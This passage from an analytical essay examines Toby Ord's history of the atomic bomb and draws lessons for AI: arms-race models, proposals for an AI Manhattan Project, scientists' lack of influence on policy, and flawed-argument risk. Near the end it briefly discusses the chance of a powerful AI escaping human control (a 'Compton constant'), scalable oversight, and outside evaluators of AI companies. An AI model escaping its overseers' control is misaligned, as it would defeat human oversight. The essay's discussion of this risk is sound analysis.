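Belfield grants that the atomic scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew at the time. So he and Ord disagree less about 1939 than his word "mistake" suggests. A reader of his essay still accused him of hindsight bias, arguing that if you can't tell what an enemy is doing, you have to weigh the possible outcomes, including a Nazi monopoly. Belfield replied that the decisions of 1939–42 were defensible, but that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would have been very useful, and that the project continued even after it came.

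Another reader objected to Belfield's choice of cases. Both of his main examples show people overestimating a rival, and he mentions only briefly that American officials expected the Soviets to take a decade to build a bomb, when they took four years. Belfield answered that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is more common.

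This is a fair reply, but it limits what we can conclude from the essay. Two cases show that fears of a race can be false even when very able people hold them, not that such fears are usually false. That possibility is enough to justify checking whether the fear is true, since checking takes far fewer resources than a crash programme.

### Would the scientists have stopped?

Ord suggests that some American scientists might have stopped work if they had learned that Germany gave up in 1942. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they did hear. Houghton's history of American scientific intelligence dates the American discovery to 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*,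 the head of the mission searching Europe for German nuclear work had concluded by November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

Only one scientist, Rotblat, resigned, leaving Los Alamos at the end of 1944. He was a Polish physicist with the British mission who had joined to deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, describes how he heard Groves remark over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he saw no reason to stay.

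He later asked others why they had not left. The most common answer was that they wanted to know whether the theory was right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide.

*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account, so its details call for some caution. Nobody disputes that he left the Manhattan Project or that he did so alone.

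Rotblat's resignation alone is weak support for Ord's suggestion, but other circumstances may have kept more scientists from leaving. The news came when the bomb was nearly finished and the United States was still fighting Japan, and security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons with colleagues. The same news in 1942, before Groves had built anything, might have changed more minds. Belfield thinks stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one. If so, information about a rival is most useful before the money is committed.

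### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Ord contrasts this history with a model that seems to imply the opposite. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

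Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But it also adds ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety, if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

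The surprise comes when the teams learn more. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own skill | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Under high enmity, full information is worst, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. The second row shows an exception noted in the paper. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it is safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves.

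In Ord's counterexample, a lack of information pushed the Americans towards a new weapon. In late 1942, they had just run their first reactor and realised that an enemy might use radioactive material as a poison. They knew almost nothing about German progress and feared that Germany was years ahead. By mid-1943, some of their best scientists were studying how to make such a weapon. They dropped the work after deciding that a German attack of this kind was unlikely.

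Ord doesn't conclude that openness is always better, because he thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own project if they had known in 1942 how much the Americans were doing. Openness speeds up a race if it reveals that a rival is close and slows it down if the rival is far behind, so its overall effect depends on which is more likely and on how people react to not knowing.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a similar answer by changing one assumption. In the 2013 model the top score always wins. They let luck play a part, so that a state's chance of winning is

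1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. When *m* is high, even a tiny lead settles the race. They find that public information is then the more dangerous kind, as in the earlier model under high enmity. When *m* is lower, public information is safer than private. In the case they plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

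They also use the bomb as an example, less convincingly. They argue that decisiveness rose between 1939 and 1942 because scientists became more certain that a bomb would work. But being sure that a bomb is possible is different from believing that a small lead will decide who gets it.

These models treat each side's skill as fixed and let each side choose only once. Two papers follow companies over time, so rivals can also use information to check whether the others are keeping to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that restraint is easier to sustain when the abilities of unreleased models are public, because any company that speeds up knows the others will soon notice and race too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that delays in seeing what rivals are doing can keep a race going forever, and that doubts about whether rivals are rational can do even more harm.

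For AI, then, telling two hostile and closely matched rivals exactly where they stand may make both reckless. But if they are trying to keep an agreement to slow down, they need to be able to check on each other.

### A Manhattan Project for AI?

In the 1940s only a government could pay for a bomb. The Manhattan Project's wartime share of US GDP, 0.4%, would be roughly $125 billion a year today. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Each company plans to spend more than the wartime share, and together they plan to spend about six times as much. The comparison is rough, because the money also pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, some of it goes abroad, and the four companies compete. But AI spending has clearly reached the scale of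 the Manhattan Project without a major political commitment in Ord's sense.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had very little evidence that China was racing to build it. Two years earlier, Belfield had warned that an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one was the most likely way to repeat the mistake.

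In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against the idea on the grounds that rivals would not accept the United States building an overwhelming advantage and could sabotage the project before it finished. Its data centres would be hard to hide and easy to attack. In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the case for racing undermines itself. If superhuman AI would give one state decisive power over the others, racing for it invites war, and the winner might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate its own citizens.

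The wartime bomb project avoided the first of these problems because Germany and Japan knew so little about it and could not reach its factories in Tennessee and Washington State. A state AI project would probably have neither protection. It also would not need to turn a promising idea into an enormous industrial effort, as Groves did. The better arguments for a state project today are that a government might guard model weights better than a company does, and that it could merge competing teams and order them to slow down. Ord's history offers little support for these arguments, since the wartime project leaked badly and its managers put speed first. He also does not recommend that governments take over AI.

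The US government's role in late 2026 is much smaller than that, and the companies still choose what to build and pay for it themselves. President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but the mission aims to apply AI to scientific research using the national laboratories' data and computers. In September 2026 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump has also set up a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, but he told foreign leaders in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

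A government considering going further would find it easier than Roosevelt did to check whether its fears were justified. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can measure how far behind those models are. Unreleased systems and secret state projects are much harder to assess, and a president would need to know about them before funding a race.

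## Scientists, politicians and the decisions to test and use the bomb

Scientists had a lot of influence over whether anyone built an atomic bomb but very little over how the United States used it. Frisch and Peierls got the British programme going with a short memorandum, and Oliphant helped to revive the American one by flying to the United States to complain. In 1944 and 1945 equally eminent scientists asked for talks with the Soviets, a harmless demonstration and a full warning to Japan, but got none of them. These later campaigners were bound to have a harder task, because they were asking a government to give up some of the advantage it had just paid for, whereas the earlier ones had been offering governments a weapon.

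### The ban on policy advice

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency, took the British findings to Roosevelt. He mentioned that in Britain scientists also advised on how to use the weapon, but Roosevelt chose not to copy this and kept nuclear policy for a small group. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the group consisted of the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and Bush's deputy, the chemist James Conant. Bush then told the project's scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord notes that one of Bush's aims was to silence Lawrence and another physicist, Arthur Compton.

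Ord thinks this was "a large mistake", because the politicians spent so little time on the subject and the scientists had many of the best ideas about it. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from the scientists, with no obligation to follow it. During the Cold War the government did something similar with RAND, a research institute that advised the military.

That would have taken almost no effort, but it might not have changed much. Bush and Conant did offer advice in a September 1944 memo, described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). They warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. That same month, Bush discovered that Roosevelt was discussing post-war nuclear policy with the British without consulting anyone. In his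 *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he wrote that the subject deserved some of the best minds available and that he feared the President was "proceeding without such advice". He added that he and Conant were not the President's normal advisers on international relations. So even the two technical men Roosevelt had included did not think post-war policy was their job.

### Bohr's plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr expected a nuclear arms race after the war. He thought the best way to avoid one was to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it and to start negotiating over its control. In Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt of this in 1944, Roosevelt sent him to persuade Churchill, and Churchill rejected the idea out of hand.

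These events probably happened in a different order. Zaidi and Dafoe put Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May and his meeting with Roosevelt in August, so Churchill had already refused by the time Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets. The suggestion that Bohr try Churchill probably reached him earlier, through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who had spoken to Roosevelt about Bohr's worries.

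A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a short memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) They rejected the idea of telling the world about the project in order to seek an international agreement. They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

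On 22 September Roosevelt told Bush about Frankfurter's visit. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the President had apparently "professed ignorance" of what Frankfurter was talking about. Bush and Groves saw little danger that Bohr would give away anything important.

Roosevelt may well have sympathised with Bohr when they met. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, concludes that he listened sympathetically and that Churchill then prevailed. But "convinced" is too strong, because Roosevelt signed a rejection of the plan within a month. He told so few people what he had signed that after his death American officials had no authenticated text. Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent a photographic copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

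Ord argues that with hindsight Bohr's plan had little downside, because Soviet spies were already getting the secrets. The Soviets had indeed known about the project since 1942. The argument is weaker for the bomb's design, because the earliest description of the implosion bomb on Ord's list of leaks is the one Theodore Hall passed on in October 1944, after Bohr met Roosevelt. Telling Stalin that the project existed would have had little downside. Making him a full partner, as Ord describes the plan, would have had more, though less than it must have seemed at the time. Bohr left the details open, including how to verify an agreement. The United States proposed international control in June 1946, in the Baruch Plan, but the talks failed by the end of the year, and Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several reasons would have been enough to make them fail.

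### The demonstration panel

After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on nuclear matters. The scientists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton advised the committee. In June it asked them whether a demonstration that killed nobody could persuade Japan to surrender.

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, among them Szilard, had just argued that the government should reveal the bomb in an uninhabited place. In a report named after their chairman, James Franck, they predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would reduce support for the United States around the world, start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. Compton passed their report on with a note complaining that they had ignored the lives the bomb might save. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson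 ever saw the report.

The four advisers replied on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems, although their first recommendation was political. Atomic Archive's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) shows that they advised the United States to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite suggestions for cooperation, which was close to what Bohr had wanted.

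Ord describes four men who searched for an alternative to using the bomb on Japan and reluctantly gave up. By Byers's chronology, their conclusion could hardly have mattered, because the Interim Committee had already agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, and historians believe Truman made his decision later that day.

The episode is also a fair test of Ord's remedy, because the government commissioned advice it was free to ignore. It accepted the part that matched its plans and mostly ignored the part about the Soviets. In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon. For commissioned advice to do what Ord hopes, it would probably need to come earlier and from people who disagree with one another.

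### Szilard's petition

Szilard had been trying to reach the President since March. His memo for Roosevelt warned, among other things, that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard an appointment, but the letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the President died. Truman's staff then sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard proposed that scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's wish to take part in making policy "made an unfavorable impression on me".

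According to Szilard, Byrnes also said Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this "a terrible reason" to drop a bomb, and he is right, because using the bomb would not recover the money.

On 17 July, Szilard and 69 co-signers tried once more with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race before deciding. Ord says that the petition went through Byrnes, who blocked it. According to the Nuclear Museum, however, Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Ord has probably confused the petition with Szilard's earlier visit to Byrnes.

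Delivering Szilard's petition faster might not have helped, because he wrote it more than six weeks after the Interim Committee made its decision. But he also wrote it because he thought it was important for many of the scientists to go on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds.

### Why the scientists failed

Ord credits the scientists with foresight and some notable successes, such as Szilard's secrecy campaign and, after the war, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal on nuclear and other man-made threats. But he sees no obvious net benefit from their efforts. Their technical work also reached the Soviets through spies, which helped start the arms race that many of them feared.

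Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's harsher explanation, in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, is that the scientists did not understand the institutions they were dealing with. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes their conclusion that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". In their view, prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to a president are not enough.

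Lerangis supports this in Palladium by comparing Szilard with Bush. Szilard had no credentials when he approached the world's best physicists in Berlin in the 1920s, but he won them over by being clever. He expected Washington to work the same way. Bush studied how Washington operated and won allies in the Army and Congress. He had Roosevelt's closest aide prepare the President for his plan to create a new research body, which Roosevelt then approved in under ten minutes. Once in charge, Bush made everyone else use official channels. He even disregarded an unofficial copy of the MAUD report until the official one arrived.

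The comparison better explains who controlled the bomb's development than who controlled its use. Bush understood Washington as well as anyone, but he couldn't get Roosevelt to take advice on what would happen after the war.

The claim that only decision-makers matter also fits badly with what happened after the war. Szilard campaigned successfully to keep the nuclear programme out of military hands, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that Oppenheimer largely drafted the plan on which Baruch based his. Neither man had the power to decide. But by then the public knew about the bomb, so scientists could appeal to newspapers, voters and Congress. During the war they could only speak privately to a few officials, and they had nothing to bargain with because hardly anyone but Rotblat was prepared to stop work.

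Langosco accepts a weaker version of the thesis, that you need a good model of the institution you hope to influence. A reader replied that Bohr and Szilard were hardly naive and that their task was simply very hard. The reader argued that experts have done better where governments were already inclined to agree with them, as with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The reader's explanation seems the best one for most of the record. It implies that AI researchers who want to restrain the use of their systems should not count on the influence they had when they asked for money to build them.

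### Was "unconditional surrender" a slip of the tongue?

Ord thinks that individuals, and sometimes accidents, changed the course of events. His most striking example is the demand that Japan surrender unconditionally, which he considers militarily unnecessary and a major obstacle to peace. He writes that the word "unconditional" entered Allied policy through a verbal mistake by Roosevelt in January 1943, that Churchill felt obliged to repeat it, and that both were then too proud to retreat. Roosevelt later said the phrase had popped into his mind at a press conference.

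A reader challenged this with documents from the same month:

- On 7 January Roosevelt told his military chiefs that he would support the "unconditional surrender concept" at the coming conference in Casablanca, according to the historian Michael Balfour.
- On 20 January Churchill wrote to his cabinet proposing to announce it, and added that Roosevelt liked the idea.
- On 22 or 23 January somebody drafted notes for the press conference that included the phrase.
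- On 24 January Roosevelt used it in public. Photographs show him holding a document, presumably those notes.

Ord replied that he had followed the historian Richard Rhodes and had not looked at the original sources. He agreed that the documents made the matter less clear, but said both leaders had described the announcement as unplanned. The documents and the leaders' accounts could both be right. The phrase was missing from the official joint statement, so Churchill may have been surprised to hear Roosevelt announce it. But Roosevelt had endorsed the policy two weeks earlier, so he could hardly have invented it by accident.

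This removes Ord's best example of chance. It also weakens his list of sixteen people who shaped the bomb's history, because two of the three things he credits to Roosevelt are the slip and the support for Bohr. His general point still holds because it depends more on people like Oliphant and Groves. Ord admits that he chose the names partly by looking at who turned out to matter, so the list can show that individuals sometimes make a large difference, but not how likely any one person is to do so.

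### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer, Teller and a few colleagues were studying whether a fission explosion could set off a much larger fusion explosion, the principle later used in the hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that either kind of bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. In theory, the heat from a single test might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans, and that reaction might spread around the world and kill everyone.

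Oppenheimer took the idea to Compton, who later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The group checked at once and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions.

The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether scientists could be certain of keeping a chain reaction under control.

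Ord credits the Americans with taking the danger seriously, but he objects to how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out external review, so an ordinary academic paper got more scrutiny than a calculation on which everyone's life depended. The people doing the calculation also wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord doubts that a handful of scientists, or one country, had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was good enough.

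Ord suggests two remedies that wartime secrecy would have allowed. One is a red team assigned to make the strongest possible case against going ahead. The other is a second team of physicists who analyse the problem separately, to see whether they reach the same answer for the same reasons. Either remedy would make an error easier to catch, but they would not answer his objection about who had the right to decide.

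### Castle Bravo and the chance of a flawed argument

Ord cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, as evidence that good physicists can get such calculations badly wrong. The Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons because they assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would contribute to the explosion. The lithium-7 reacted too, and the yield was about 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died, so Ord understates the result when he calls it "a minor international incident".

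Ord had worked out the general problem with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate that a risk is tiny, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose the experts put the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. Then

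0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the original calculation more precise would therefore achieve almost nothing, while checking it for mistakes could achieve a lot.

The formula also shows how much Ord's second team could reduce the risk. If each team has a 1% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. But the second team doesn't help if both rely on the same mistaken assumption, as two groups at Los Alamos might easily have done by assuming that lithium-7 was inert.

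The bad prediction of Castle Bravo's yield is, as a single case, very weak evidence of how often such arguments fail. Ord picked it because it is famous, and he doesn't count the calculations that turned out right. The two problems also differ, because predicting a yield requires an accurate number, whereas the 1942 group only had to show that burning air loses energy faster than it produces it. A threefold error would matter only if their safety margin was smaller than that, and Ord does not give the margin.

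However, the mistake in 1954 was to leave out a reaction that nobody thought important, and a similar omission could have undermined the 1942 argument. The demand for an error rate below 1% is also very hard to meet. To be 95% confident of it from experience alone, you would need about 300 comparable calculations without a failure, and no such record existed in 1942. Castle Bravo therefore supports Ord's modest claim that nobody could be sure the risk was low enough, though it doesn't establish that the risk was high. The safe outcome doesn't settle the question either, because a test with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster would almost always end safely.

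### Outside review of AI developers

Some AI researchers want companies to make a similar calculation. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark called for developers to estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark estimated it at above 90%. The constant's name comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb project if the odds of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists in the 1942 group, later denied there had been any such odds.

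The physicists of 1942 could use well-tested laws about how hot gases gain and lose energy, but nobody has comparable laws for how an AI system much more capable than its overseers will behave. For AI, the chance of a flawed argument in the formula above would therefore be far higher than 1%, and a Compton constant would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it. Asking companies for one could still be useful if they had to publish those assumptions for others to challenge.

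AI companies have also begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

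This is better than what happened in 1942, when nobody outside the project could check anything. But the outsiders' new rights cover only what they can see and publish, and the companies still decide whether to go ahead. METR also works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both reviews. Neither arrangement is a red team in Ord's sense unless somebody has the specific job of arguing that the company should stop.

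### Two meanings of "conservative"

Teller's pessimistic assumptions were "conservative" in the sense that he assumed things might be more dangerous than he really expected. Ord points out that scientists often use the word in the opposite sense, to mean that one should not expect dramatic results. Szilard and Fermi misunderstood each other in this way in 1939. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and take precautions.

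The right assumption for a careful person depends on which outcome they fear. Leaving lithium-7 out of the Castle Bravo calculation guarded against predicting a larger explosion than the bomb would produce, but it was reckless if the worry was fallout.

Forecasts of AI raise the same problem. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord doesn't commit to an early or a late date. His median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, just as a mayor should not ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano erupts next year. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be going beyond precaution and betting on an early date. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the world within three years has little reason to found a research field or train students, but if it takes fifteen,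 that may be the work that was needed and not done.
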